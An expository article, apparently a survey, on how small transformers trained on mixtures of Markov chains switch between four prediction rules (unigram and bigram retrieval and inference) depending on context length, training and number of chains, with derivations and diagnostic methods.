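# How context length changes the algorithm a transformer uses on mixtures of Markov chains

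## The experiment: a transformer trained on a fixed set of Markov chains

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to adapt to a pattern in its input without any change to its weights. For example, a user types three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, and a large language model continues with the French for the fourth. The model may have recognised translation, a task that appeared many times in its training data, and used what it had stored, or it may have inferred a rule from the three examples alone. These explanations are hard to separate with ordinary text, because nobody has a list of the tasks in the training data.

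Researchers study small networks on artificial data because they can choose what generates it. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on random sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. They found that the networks predict the next state in one of four ways. A network either recognises a memorised chain or estimates the statistics directly from the sequence, and in either case it uses counts of single states or counts of transitions. The dominant method depends on how much context the network has seen, how long it has trained and how many chains generated the training data.

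### Markov chains and KL divergence

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. Its transition matrix T is a table with one row for each current state. The entry T(i, j) is the probability that state j follows state i, so every row adds up to 1.

Take a chain with two states, A and B. After an A comes another A with probability 0.9 and a B with probability 0.1; after a B, either state follows with probability 0.5. Over a long run, A fills five sixths of the sequence and B one sixth. These long-run shares are the chain's stationary distribution π, and a further step of the chain leaves them as they are:

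π(j) = Σᵢ π(i) T(i, j)

Two different chains can have the same stationary distribution. Suppose that in a second chain, A comes next with probability five sixths whatever the current state is. The shares of A and B are again five sixths and one sixth, but a B now follows a B only one time in six, compared with half the time in the first chain. You can tell these chains apart by counting pairs of neighbouring states, but not by counting only As and Bs.

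The usual score for a prediction is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a prediction q and a true distribution p over the same states,

KL(q‖p) = Σⱼ q(j) log [q(j) / p(j)]

The divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two distributions agree exactly. Its value depends on the order of the distributions, and Park and colleagues put the prediction first. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the network predicts 0.5 and 0.5, their order gives 0.51 nats and the reverse order gives 0.37.

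### The training data

The main experiments use chains with C = 10 states. The number of chains, K, takes ten values, doubling from 4 to 2,048. Before training, the experimenters draw each row of every transition matrix from a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters set to 1, which makes every list of ten probabilities that sum to 1 equally likely. The rows are uneven but not extreme, and the most likely next state has a probability of about 0.29 on average. The K matrices stay fixed throughout training.

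To make one training sequence, a program picks one of the K chains at random, draws the first state from that chain's stationary distribution and follows the transition matrix until the sequence has 512 states. Each state is one token, the basic unit of a transformer's input. The sequence doesn't include a label for the chain that produced it. The chains' selection probabilities are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, so some chains are picked more often than others, but Park and colleagues report that the precise values had no interesting effect.

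Every training step uses a fresh batch of 128 sequences. There are 10⁵¹² possible sequences of this length, so in practice the network never sees the same one twice, and memorising sequences would not help it. It can, however, memorise the transition matrices. A ten-state matrix has 90 free numbers, nine for each row. Four chains have 360 in total, which the network can easily store, but 2,048 chains have about 184,000, more than the baseline network's roughly 100,000 weights (estimated from its layer sizes).

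Park and colleagues in effect combined the task from one earlier study with the adjustable number of tasks from another. In the first, *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, mostly with two or three states, and drew a new transition matrix for every training sequence. Because the supply of chains was unlimited, there was nothing to memorise, and the networks ended up counting transitions after an intermediate stage of counting single states. In the second, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used linear regression, where a task is a hidden list of eight coefficients that the network has to infer from at most 16 noisy examples. They varied how many such tasks the training data contained. Networks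 trained on few tasks did well on those and badly on new ones. Past a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training data brought the networks closer to the best possible method for new tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, later described this whole family of experiments as learning a finite mixture of tasks. They also added a simpler version of the Markov setup in which the network sees balls drawn from one of K urns. Each ball is drawn independently of the last, so only the counts of each type matter.

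### The transformer

At every position in a sequence, a transformer outputs a probability for each possible next token. It first replaces each state with a vector, a list of 64 numbers in the baseline model. This vector is the initial value of the position's residual stream, a running total to which every later component adds its output.

Attention is the only component that moves information from one position to another. At position n it computes a score for each position i up to and including n. The score depends on the contents of the two residual streams and on the distance between them. A softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

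A(n, i) = exp(score(n, i)) / Σₘ exp(score(n, m)), with m running from 1 to n

Finally, the attention block computes a vector v(i) from each of these positions and adds the weighted average Σᵢ A(n, i) v(i) to the stream at n. If all the weights are equal, the average contains the share of each state in the context so far, which amounts to counting single states. If nearly all the weight falls on position n − 1, attention copies the previous state. A block may run several such comparisons in parallel, and each is called an attention head.

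The other component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It expands the 64 numbers to 256, applies a nonlinear function to each and compresses the results to 64. One attention block and one MLP make a layer. The network of Park and colleagues has two layers, followed by a linear map that produces ten numbers, one for each state. A final softmax turns these into probabilities. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) repeated the experiment in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* and describe this as the simplest architecture known from experiments to carry out all four prediction rules.

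Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability the network gave to the state that came next, averaged over all positions. The network is therefore trained to predict after one token, after two, and so on through the sequence. After training, the learned weights stay fixed, and any further adaptation happens in the attention weights and residual streams as the network processes the context.

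Gibson and colleagues changed a few details. They picked the chains with equal probability, typically used sequences of 256 tokens, and set the learning rate to 0.001 instead of Park and colleagues' 0.0006. Thresholds in K from the two papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

### The test

Each test sequence comes from either one of the K training chains or a new chain with a newly drawn transition matrix. The literature calls these in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests, respectively. The network has never seen the test sequence, even when it comes from a training chain. A new chain is new only in a limited sense, because the rows of its matrix come from the same Dirichlet distribution as those of the training chains.

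The aim is to recover the whole transition matrix that the network's predictions imply. One sequence yields only one row of it, the row for the state in which the sequence ends. For each test chain Park and colleagues therefore generate ten sequences of equal length, each ending in a different state, and collect the ten predictions into a matrix T̂. They then compare it with the true matrix T:

KL(T̂‖T) = Σᵢ π(i) Σⱼ T̂(i, j) log [T̂(i, j) / T(i, j)]

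The factor π(i) weights each row by how often the true chain visits that state, so a bad prediction after a rare state adds little to the score. The published scores are averages over 30 repetitions. The score differs slightly from the training loss, which corresponds to a KL divergence with the truth as the first argument, but both reach their minimum only when the prediction is exactly right.

Park and colleagues give the network 400 tokens of context unless they state otherwise. In 400 tokens, each of the ten states appears about 40 times on average, and each of the 100 possible transitions about four times. Twenty tokens contain only 19 transitions, so at least 81 of the 100 possible transitions have not yet appeared. At that point, a network that has memorised the right transition matrix has a large advantage over one that has to estimate it.

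### Context length, sequence length and training steps

Three quantities in this experiment are easy to confuse.

- The context length t is the number of tokens that a trained network has seen when it makes a prediction. An experimenter can change it at test time by feeding in a longer or shorter sequence.
- The training sequence length L is the length of the sequences used in training, 512 tokens for Park and colleagues. It is a fixed property of a training run. The usual test context of 400 tokens lies within it, so the test does not also probe positions that the network never trained on.
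- The number of training steps s counts updates to the weights. The main runs last 107,978 steps, which at 128 sequences a step makes about 13.8 million sequences and 7 billion tokens.

All three are in some sense "how much data the network has seen", and some papers use "context length" for L. The number of chains, K, also interacts with the number of steps, s. By the end of a run, each chain has supplied about 3.5 million sequences on average if K = 4, and about 6,700 if K = 2,048. Raising K at a fixed s thus gives the network more matrices to memorise and fewer sequences from each.

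The papers also define N differently, as the number of chains in Park and colleagues, the sequence length in Gibson and colleagues, and the number of training steps in Wurgaft and colleagues. From here on, K, C, t, L and s have the meanings given in the first two columns of the table.

| Quantity | Symbol | Park and colleagues | Gibson and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues | Edelman and colleagues | Raventós and colleagues |
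|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chains or tasks | K | N | K | D | unlimited | M |
| Number of states | C | k | C | m | k | does not apply |
| Context length, or position reached in the sequence | t | l_eval | n | i | p | k |
| Training sequence length | L | l | N | C | t | K |
| Training steps | s | no letter | t | N | no letter | N |

### What the phase diagram plots

A phase diagram for this experiment has K, s and t as its axes. Each point is one combination of settings, and its colour shows which of the four prediction rules best describes the network there. Park and colleagues use the term "algorithmic phase" for a continuous range of settings in which a single rule explains the network's predictions. "Phase" comes from physics, but here it does not imply a thermodynamic transition, and some of the boundaries are gradual. Most of the published diagrams plot K against s with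 the context fixed at 400 tokens.

Changing K requires new matrices and a new network trained from scratch, while changing s requires only a copy of the same network saved earlier or later in training. Changing t leaves the network as it is. When the best-fitting rule changes with t, the same weights have therefore switched to a different way of predicting because the input got longer, whereas a change along K or s involves comparing different sets of weights.

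Park and colleagues also mapped the KL divergence over the three axes. On training chains, it falls with more context, more training and fewer chains, as expected. On new chains, it can rise or fall as training continues and as the context grows, so a longer context sometimes makes the network's predictions worse.

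## Four ways to predict the next state, and how their errors fall with context

The four prediction rules are explicit formulas, so we can compute each rule's prediction and error on a given sequence without training a network. The errors shrink at very different speeds as the context grows, except that on new chains the errors of the two retrieval rules mostly grow.

### The formulas

Take a context x₁, …, x_t that ends in state i. Let n(j) be the number of times state j appears in it, n(a, b) the number of times b comes directly after a, and d(i) the number of departures from i, which counts every appearance of i except the last.

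Unigram inference predicts each state by its share of the context, whatever the current state is:

q(j) = n(j) / t

Bigram inference uses only what followed earlier occurrences of the current state:

q(j) = [n(i, j) + 1] / [d(i) + C]

The two retrieval rules need a memorised list of the K training matrices T₁, …, T_K. Both predict with a weighted average of the rows that these matrices have for the current state,

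q(j) = Σₖ wₖ Tₖ(i, j)

where the weights wₖ add up to 1. They differ in how they set the weights. In unigram retrieval, a chain's weight depends on how probable its stationary distribution πₖ makes the states in the context:

wₖ ∝ pₖ Πⱼ πₖ(j)^n(j)

In bigram retrieval, it depends on how probable the chain makes the transitions:

wₖ ∝ pₖ Πₐ,ᵦ Tₖ(a, b)^n(a, b)

Here pₖ is the probability with which the training program picks chain k. The sign ∝ means "proportional to".

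Park and colleagues abbreviate the rules as Uni-Inf, Bi-Inf, Uni-Ret and Bi-Ret. Gibson and colleagues call them 1-Gen, 2-Gen, 1-Mem and 2-Mem, for generalising or memorising with one-point or two-point statistics. Their formulas differ slightly from Park and colleagues' because they add 1 to every count in unigram inference as well and include the probability of the first state in bigram retrieval.

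Unigram retrieval counts only states, but it can still predict transitions because it uses memorised transition matrices. If the context consists mostly of As and only one memorised chain spends most of its time in A, the state counts are enough to identify that chain, and its matrix gives the right probabilities for whatever state comes last. Unigram inference has no memorised matrix to use, so it makes the same prediction after every state. Park and colleagues also tried two rules that identify a chain and then predict from its stationary distribution instead of its matrix. They dropped both because neither added much to the description of the trained networks.

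### One Bayesian formula with two choices

A Bayesian predictor starts with a prior, a probability for each transition matrix that might have produced the sequence. It multiplies each by the likelihood, the probability of the observed context under that matrix, and predicts with the average of all the matrices weighted by the result:

q(j) = ∫ P(T | x₁, …, x_t) T(i, j) dT, with P(T | x₁, …, x_t) ∝ P(x₁, …, x_t | T) P(T)

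Gibson and colleagues describe the four rules as coming from two choices in this formula, the prior and the likelihood. If the prior allows only the K training matrices, the integral becomes a sum over K terms and the result is retrieval. If it allows every matrix that the Dirichlet distribution could produce, the result is inference. The likelihood can treat the context as a series of transitions or as a bag of independent states.

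Retrieval and inference are therefore both Bayesian. "Memorising" and "generalising" describe which chains the predictor's prior allows. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) uses the same pair of priors for mixtures of six-state Markov chains, biased dice and linear regression.

Before any data, each row of the transition matrix has a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1. Edelman and colleagues show that, given the context, the row for state i has a Dirichlet distribution with parameters n(i, j) + 1. The bigram inference formula above is the mean of this distribution. Adding 1 to each count is like adding one imaginary transition from i to each of the C states, and it keeps the prediction for an unseen transition above zero. The first state is drawn from the stationary distribution, so it also carries a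 little information about the matrix. The derivation ignores this information, which soon becomes negligible.

Statisticians call this formula Laplace smoothing. In *From Markov to Laplace*, a study of sequence models on Markov chains, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) recall that it minimizes expected cross-entropy loss when each sequence comes from a newly drawn matrix. As the context grows, it also has the best worst-case performance across all possible matrices, so its good performance doesn't depend much on the prior being right.

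Unigram inference fits the scheme less neatly because it would need the prior distribution of the stationary distribution π, which has no simple formula when the number of states is finite. Gibson and colleagues substitute a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which yields [n(j) + 1] / (t + C). The substitute is rough because it is too spread out. In a random ten-state chain, a state's long-run share averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, while the uniform Dirichlet has a standard deviation of 0.09. Adding about ten to each count would suit these chains better than adding one, though the difference hardly matters once the context grows from 20 tokens to 400.

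### A two-state example

Suppose two memorised chains each have states A and B. One stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and the other switches with probability 0.9. Both spend half their time in each state, so counting states cannot distinguish them.

The context AAAABBBB contains six stays and one switch. After the first state, the staying chain gives it a probability of 0.9⁶ × 0.1, and the switching chain 0.1⁶ × 0.9. The ratio is 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1 in favour of the staying chain. If both chains were equally likely beforehand, the four rules give these predictions for the next state:

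| Rule | Evidence in AAAABBBB | Probability of another B |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | equal weight for both chains | 0.5 |
| Bigram retrieval | 59,049 to 1 for the staying chain | 0.9 |
| Unigram inference | four Bs among eight states | 0.5 |
| Bigram inference | three earlier Bs, each followed by a B | 0.8 |

If the staying chain produced the sequence, the right answer is 0.9. Bigram retrieval's estimate is very close to that after seven transitions. Bigram inference's estimate is also above one half, but it uses only three relevant observations, and the two imaginary ones pull it back towards one half.

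The context ABABABAB has the same number of As and Bs, so both unigram rules again predict 0.5. Its seven switches favour the switching chain by 9⁷ (almost 4.8 million) to 1, so bigram retrieval gives another B a probability of 0.1.

This example is extreme because the stationary distributions are identical. Two random ten-state chains nearly always have slightly different stationary distributions, so unigram retrieval does work on the training chains, given a longer context.

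### How fast counting improves

The figures below are for C = 10 and uniform Dirichlet rows. Unless the text names a source, they are calculated directly from the formulas rather than taken from the papers, and several are approximations. These calculations use the KL divergence with the true distribution first, KL(T‖T̂), to match the training loss. Park and colleagues put the prediction first, so their scores differ somewhat.

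Start with bigram inference. Estimating C probabilities from n independent observations costs about (C − 1)/2n nats on average, half a nat divided by n for each free number. In a context of t tokens, state i supplies about π(i)t observations of its own row. The score weights that row by π(i), so the stationary distribution cancels:

Σᵢ π(i) × (C − 1) / [2π(i)t] = C(C − 1) / 2t

With ten states this is 45/t, or 0.11 nats at 400 tokens. The approximation leaves out the imaginary transitions, which reduce the error slightly, and the exact average is nearer 0.08. Rounded, the error is about 0.1 nats, both in this direction and in the one Park and colleagues use. Doubling the context roughly halves it.

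At short lengths 45/t is far too high. Without any context, bigram inference predicts every state with probability 0.1, which costs 0.37 nats.

Unigram inference also gets more accurate counts from a longer context, but what it estimates is π, which isn't the distribution of the next state. Its error therefore levels off at

Σᵢ π(i) Σⱼ T(i, j) log [T(i, j) / π(j)]

Gibson and colleagues derive the same expression as the difference between the limiting losses of the two inference rules. It measures how much knowing the current state helps predict the next one. It is zero only if every row of the matrix is the same, and more context does not lower it. For random ten-state chains it averages 0.33 nats (about 0.48 in the other direction).

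| Context length t | Unigram inference (add-one version) | Bigram inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.004 |

At 20 tokens unigram inference does worse than a uniform guess because it gives too much weight to chance differences between the counts. Bigram inference is more accurate than unigram inference at every length after the start, even though it has to estimate 90 numbers rather than nine. Its prior is the right one for these chains and keeps its predictions close to uniform until the evidence justifies more. Counting states is therefore not a sensible response to short contexts, so the state-counting stage that Edelman and colleagues saw during training must come from how the network learns.

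Park and colleagues use a version of unigram inference that gives a probability of exactly zero to any state that hasn't appeared yet. When the prediction comes first in the divergence, such a state adds nothing to the score. When the truth comes first, or in the training loss, the error would be infinite without the added 1.

### How fast retrieval finds a training chain

Retrieval has a much easier problem, because it only has to pick one matrix from a list of K. Compare the chain that produced the context with one rival from the list. Each transition changes the ratio of their likelihoods, and the logarithm of this ratio grows on average by

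Σᵢ π(i) Σⱼ T(i, j) log [T(i, j) / T_rival(i, j)]

nats per token. For two independently drawn matrices with uniform Dirichlet rows, the average is exactly 1 − 1/C, or 0.9 nats with ten states. In one token, then, the true chain gains a factor of about 2.5 on a typical rival.

If all K chains are equally likely at first, the odds against the true chain are about K to 1, and overcoming them takes ln K nats of evidence. At 0.9 nats per token, this takes 5 tokens for K = 64 and 8 to 9 for K = 2,048. Multiplying the number of chains by 32 therefore adds only about four tokens.

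State counts give much weaker evidence than transition counts. Each state's long-run share depends on all ten rows of the transition matrix, so most of the differences between two chains' rows average out. The stationary distributions of two random chains differ by only 0.08 to 0.09 nats, about a tenth of the figure for transitions. Unigram retrieval therefore needs about ten times as much context, or about 50 tokens for K = 64 and 90 for K = 2,048.

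These estimates are for a typical rival, and the closest rival takes longer to rule out. With 2,047 rivals, some will by chance fit the first few transitions nearly as well as the true chain. To count all the rivals together, we can use the average likelihood of a context over all possible matrices, which equals the probability that bigram inference would give that context, token by token. The true chain's likelihood therefore matches the combined likelihood of its rivals when the errors of bigram inference, summed from the first token onwards, reach ln K. This takes about 12 tokens for K = 64 and 22 for K = 2,048.

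From then on the error falls exponentially. If L is the likelihood of the true chain and L′ that of an equally probable rival, the rival's weight is at most L′/(L + L′), which is never more than ½√(L′/L). Averaged over contexts from the true chain, this bound shrinks at every token by a factor of roughly

ρ = Σⱼ √[T(i, j) T_rival(i, j)]

The factor ρ measures how much the two rows overlap. It is 1 for identical rows and about 0.8 for two random ones. With 128 chains and typical overlap, the total weight on the wrong chains is below 1% after about 40 tokens. It takes somewhat more tokens when some wrong chains closely resemble the true one.

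Gibson and colleagues computed the losses of all four ideal predictors on training chains at K = 128. Bigram retrieval comes close to its final performance at around 100 tokens and unigram retrieval at around 1,000. Bigram inference matches bigram retrieval only near 10,000 tokens. The two retrieval lengths are much greater than the roughly 5 and 55 tokens that the typical-rival formula gives for 128 chains, because the formula gives the context needed to match one typical rival, while near-final performance requires ruling out every rival. The tenfold difference between the two retrieval lengths is as expected.

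Two theoretical papers presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) generalize this. *A Unified Perspective on Task Retrieval and Learning in In-Context Learning* analyses finite mixtures of Markov chains. With few chains, the Bayesian predictor retrieves the training chain most compatible with the prompt, and its error decays exponentially with prompt length. A two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer can implement this retrieval.

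The other paper, *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026), covers a much wider range of tasks, including ones that vary continuously. It proves that the posterior's average distance from the true task shrinks at least in proportion to log(1/p)/t, up to a term of order log(t)/t, where p is the prior probability (or density) of that task. For K equally likely chains, log(1/p) is ln K, the same quantity as above. The 1/t guarantee is weaker than exponential decay, which is reasonable because a continuous family contains tasks almost identical to the true one. The log(1/p) term also means that a chain ten times rarer in training than the others needs an extra ln 10 nats of evidence, or between two and three more tokens when using transitions.

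### Why retrieval gets worse on new chains

The inference rules don't use the list of training chains, so their errors are the same on training chains and new ones. The prior used in retrieval excludes new chains because their matrices aren't on the list. On a new chain, a longer context can only concentrate the weights on whichever memorised matrix fits best.

More context can make retrieval's predictions worse when the matrix is new. With little context, retrieval averages over all 2,048 memorised matrices, and as context grows it finds the best fit among them more reliably. But Park and colleagues point out that in ten dimensions the average is usually closer to a new matrix than the nearest memorised matrix is.

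Suppose that random matrices lie at a Euclidean distance r from their common average. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem two such matrices are about √2 × r apart, further than either is from the average. In two dimensions, a few dozen random points would be enough for one of them to land close to any new point. But the number of points needed grows exponentially with the dimension, and the space of ten-state matrices has 90 dimensions.

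In KL divergence, the average of all possible matrices (0.1 in every entry) is 0.37 nats from a new ten-state chain, while a typical memorised chain is 0.9 nats away. The nearest of 64 memorised chains is roughly 0.6 nats away, and the nearest of 2,048 is a little over 0.5. The list would need several million chains before the nearest was usually closer than the average matrix. KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and the true chain goes first here because ranking the memorised chains by their likelihood on a long context amounts to ranking them by this divergence.

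Park and colleagues checked the effect by simulation with 30 random seeds. As the number of states increased, the divergence from the nearest training matrix grew quickly, while the divergence from the average grew much less. The size of the list made only a mild difference.

On a new chain, the error of bigram retrieval starts near 0.37 nats and ends at 0.5 to 0.6. If the list of memorised chains is long, the error can fall at first, because the weighted average of the chains shifts towards matrices that resemble the true one. It rises once only a few chains share the weight. Unigram retrieval takes longer to settle and ends with a larger error, because it selects a chain with a similar stationary distribution, whose transitions may be almost unrelated to the true ones. Its final error is 0.8 to 0.9 nats, hardly better than picking a memorised chain at random.

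Azizian and Hasan reach a compatible conclusion in a more general setting, where the error no longer approaches zero as context grows if the prior gives the true task zero probability. From the distance argument, we also see why the error can increase.

### The best rule on the training chains

During training, every sequence comes from one of the K chains, so the prior of bigram retrieval is correct. Because the next state depends only on the current one, the transitions contain all the information about which chain produced the sequence, apart from what the first state adds (Gibson and colleagues include it). Bigram retrieval therefore has the lowest possible expected loss on training chains, at t = 5 as well as at t = 400. If q* is the prediction of bigram retrieval, the average loss of any other prediction q is higher by KL(q*‖q).

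In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) similarly split a trained network's total error into a "Bayes gap" and a "posterior variance", but for in-context learning in general. The Bayes gap measures how far the network is from the optimal predictor, and the posterior variance is the uncertainty about the task that remains even with the optimal predictor.

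Bigram retrieval averages over a set of chains that includes the true one, so it gives a whole sequence at least pₖ times the probability that the true chain gives it. If the chains are equally likely, its total loss over the sequence therefore exceeds that of a predictor told the true chain by at most ln K nats. For K = 2,048, this bound is 7.6 nats, or 0.015 per token in a training sequence of 512 tokens. The excess loss of bigram inference over the same sequence is about 70 nats, or 0.14 per token. Training therefore rewards the network for memorising even 2,048 chains, if it can.

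*A Unified Perspective on Task Retrieval and Learning in In-Context Learning* also shows that with many chains the optimal rule approaches the empirical one, which counts transitions in the prompt. Bigram retrieval can still be optimal in this case. When the list of memorised matrices is long enough, many of them fit the context about equally well, and their weighted average gives nearly the same predictions as counting.

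How many chains count as "many" depends on the context length. With 2,048 chains, the rules stay close for roughly the first 20 tokens, until the true chain is as probable as the other chains combined. For the rules to agree at 400 tokens, there would have to be more than 10²⁵ chains by the same sum of errors, far more than any experiment used. At the usual test length, retrieval is therefore the best rule on training chains for every K from 4 to 2,048, and a network that counts transitions there is not optimal.

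The transformer may have fallen short because training ended too soon or because it cannot store the matrices accurately enough. The ideal predictor has unlimited memory, but Gibson and colleagues note that a real network's limits could reverse the order at large K, so that counting transitions gives a lower loss than imperfect retrieval. The ICML analysis also finds that architectural constraints can favour counting, because it uses less of the network's capacity than storing many matrices.

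## How to tell which rule a network is using

Researchers have to infer which rule a trained network follows from its predictions. The size of the error alone is a poor guide, because with 400 tokens from a training chain, bigram retrieval and bigram inference differ by only about 0.1 nats, and a network could score somewhere in between for many reasons. Park and colleagues therefore designed one test for each of the two choices that distinguish the rules, and then fitted the network's predictions as a mixture of all four rules.

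As before, figures without a named source are calculated from the formulas.

### Shuffling the context

The first test shuffles the states in the context and measures how much the prediction worsens. Shuffling preserves the counts of single states but destroys the transitions. The contexts AAAABBBB and ABABABAB from the earlier example are shuffled versions of each other, so the unigram rules make the same prediction for both. The bigram rules predict that B is more likely after AAAABBBB and A is more likely after ABABABAB, with bigram inference's probability of a B falling from 0.8 in the first context to 0.2 in the second.

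The score is called bigram utilisation:

utilisation = ⟨[KL(T̂_shuffled‖T) − KL(T̂‖T)] / KL(T_π‖T)⟩

T is the true transition matrix, and T̂ and T̂_shuffled are the network's predicted matrices before and after shuffling. Every row of T_π is the stationary distribution π. Angle brackets denote an average over sequences from training chains. Results below 0 are set to 0, and results above 1 are set to 1. The denominator is the error at which unigram inference levels off, about 0.48 nats.

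Unigram inference scores 0 because shuffling doesn't change its prediction. Bigram inference depends on token order, and a shuffled context resembles independent draws from π. Shuffling a 400-token context raises its error from about 0.1 to 0.55 nats, which gives a score of about 0.9. The error of bigram retrieval can rise even more, since the shuffled transitions may lead it to select the wrong memorised chain, and a typical wrong chain is 0.9 nats away. Its score could exceed 1 if it weren't capped.

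### Comparing the prediction with the training set

The second test looks for traces of the memorised matrices. The experimenters draw a second set of K random matrices that the network has never seen. They then give the network a sequence from a chain in neither set and check which set contains the closer match to its predicted matrix:

proximity = ⟨1 − min KL(T_train‖T̂) / min KL(T_random‖T̂)⟩

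Each minimum runs over all K matrices in its set, and the score again stays between 0 and 1. A network that only counts should be about equally close to both sets, so the ratio is about 1 and the score about 0. If the network reproduces a training matrix exactly, the numerator is 0 and the score is 1.

The sets have to be the same size because a larger set usually contains a closer match by chance. The test chain also has to be new, because on sequences from a training chain even pure counting would end up near a training matrix and score about 0.8. One line in the paper's appendix, however, describes averaging over training-chain sequences.

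Together the two scores identify the rule:

| | Low proximity | High proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation | unigram inference | unigram retrieval |
| High utilisation | bigram inference | bigram retrieval |

The proximity test needs a fairly long context. With only a few tokens, retrieval still averages over many memorised matrices, and that average is about equally far from both sets.

Park and colleagues checked the resulting map by measuring the KL divergence between the network's predictions and those of each rule. The divergence for each rule was small in the region where the two tests had indicated that rule, regardless of the order in which the two distributions were compared.

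They also gave the network a context that a random chain would almost never produce, the states 0, 1, 2 repeated many times, and let it continue by always choosing the most probable state. In the unigram inference phase, its predictions didn't depend on the last state. In the bigram inference phase, it continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. After further training moved the same network to bigram retrieval, it instead followed the training chain with the most similar transitions, and its accuracy fell to one third.

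### Fitting a weighted sum of the four rules

The two tests sort networks into four boxes, but a network may be between boxes. Linear interpolation of algorithms, or LIA, estimates how much each rule contributes. It looks for the four weights that minimise

⟨[q_network − Σₐ wₐ qₐ]²⟩, with wₐ ≥ 0 and Σₐ wₐ = 1

where qₐ is the prediction of rule a. The fit uses sequences from 300 independently chosen chains, all from the training distribution. Park and colleagues chose squared error over KL divergence because it avoids numerical problems and gave similar results when the fit was good.

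For the staying and switching chains from before, the table gives the probability of another B under each rule, along with the output of an imaginary network.

| Context | Unigram retrieval | Bigram retrieval | Unigram inference | Bigram inference | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAABBBB | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| AAAAAABB | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The first context alone does not determine the weights. A mixture of 60% bigram retrieval and 40% bigram inference gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86, and so does a mixture of 90% bigram retrieval and 10% of either unigram rule.

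Only the 60/40 mixture also matches the second context. It gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.81, the observed value, while the mixture with unigram retrieval gives 0.86 and the one with unigram inference gives 0.84 (0.835 before rounding). No other set of non-negative weights fits both contexts exactly. If negative weights were allowed, infinitely many sets would fit, because the errors of one rule could cancel those of another.

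### How good is the fit?

The remaining squared error is on the order of 0.001 in most settings and rises to about 0.005 at the boundaries between phases, where it is highest. Park and colleagues consider this almost perfect, since the probabilities in a prediction add up to 1.

A stricter test is to compare the residuals with the distance between the rules themselves. On a training chain at 400 tokens, the squared difference between bigram retrieval and bigram inference, summed over the ten states, is only about 0.016. If the reported residuals are also sums over states, as the formula suggests, 0.001 is still a good fit, but 0.005 would be almost a third of that difference and harder to ignore.

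A fit with four adjustable weights might also produce impressive maps from meaningless ingredients. To check this, the experimenters fitted four arbitrary decoy rules:

- a fixed random transition matrix
- a fixed random distribution, whatever the current state
- a probability of 0.2 for each even-numbered state and zero for the odd ones
- certainty that state 0 comes next.

When the decoys were the only rules included, their weights hardly changed during training and no phases appeared. With all eight rules included, the decoys' weights were near zero everywhere and the original map reappeared.

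This is a fairly easy test because none of the decoys uses the context to estimate anything. The two extra retrieval rules that predict from a stationary distribution provide a harder test. One of them, which identifies the chain from state counts, received a small weight, mainly at large K. It overlapped with unigram inference there, as expected when the list contains nearly every plausible stationary distribution. The four rules are therefore a good description, but other rules close to them might fit almost as well.

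Weights fitted only on training chains also predict the error on new chains, which is more convincing evidence. The experimenters kept the weights and recomputed the four rules' predictions for new chains. Wrong weights would give clearly wrong predictions of the error there, because bigram inference is far more accurate than retrieval on new chains. For a network trained on 64 chains, the weighted sum reproduced both the sudden fall in the error and its later slow rise. It also worked for a network trained on 128 chains with a different positional encoding. When bigram inference appeared in that network, the error changed considerably on new chains but barely changed on training chains.

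However, the predicted error on new chains was always slightly too high, so the network did a little better on them than a fixed mixture would. Park and colleagues suggest that some circuit may trigger bigram retrieval more readily on sequences from training chains. If so, the weights depend partly on the input, and a single set of four weights is only an average.

### Average distance from four ideal predictors

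Gibson and colleagues skip the fitting and measure how far the network is from each rule. For a rule with prediction q, the distance is

D = ½⟨KL(q‖q_network)⟩_training chains + ½⟨KL(q‖q_network)⟩_new chains

Each average covers every position in sequences of 256 tokens. The averages were computed for networks trained on 8 to 1,024 chains, at checkpoints up to a million training steps, using 8K sequences from training chains and 2,048 from new chains each time. The networks were nearly always close to one of the four rules, and the regions had the same arrangement as in the earlier maps. Two groups using different measures agree, so the phases are unlikely to be an artifact of LIA.

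Including new chains helps because the predictions of retrieval and inference differ most on them. But averaging over positions combines contexts of one token and 256 tokens into a single number, so a network that retrieves in short contexts and counts in long ones would seem to match neither rule closely.

The measure is also unreliable in two known cases. At large K, the network can look close to both unigram rules at once, because both are then fairly similar to a uniform guess. And when most transitions in the chains are very rare, the measure doesn't detect the bigram retrieval phase, even though the phase is visible in the training loss. Gibson and colleagues think the ideal retrieval rule probably makes extreme predictions on new chains in this case, so even a network that retrieves well on training chains ends up far from that rule.

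When only two rules matter, Wurgaft and colleagues use a relative distance that is 0 if the network matches the first rule, 1 if it matches the second and 0.5 if it is equally far from both.

### Sampling from the network's own continuations

All these methods compare predictions. But a Bayesian prediction for a Markov chain depends only on the average of the transition matrices that are still plausible, and very different sets of matrices can have the same average.

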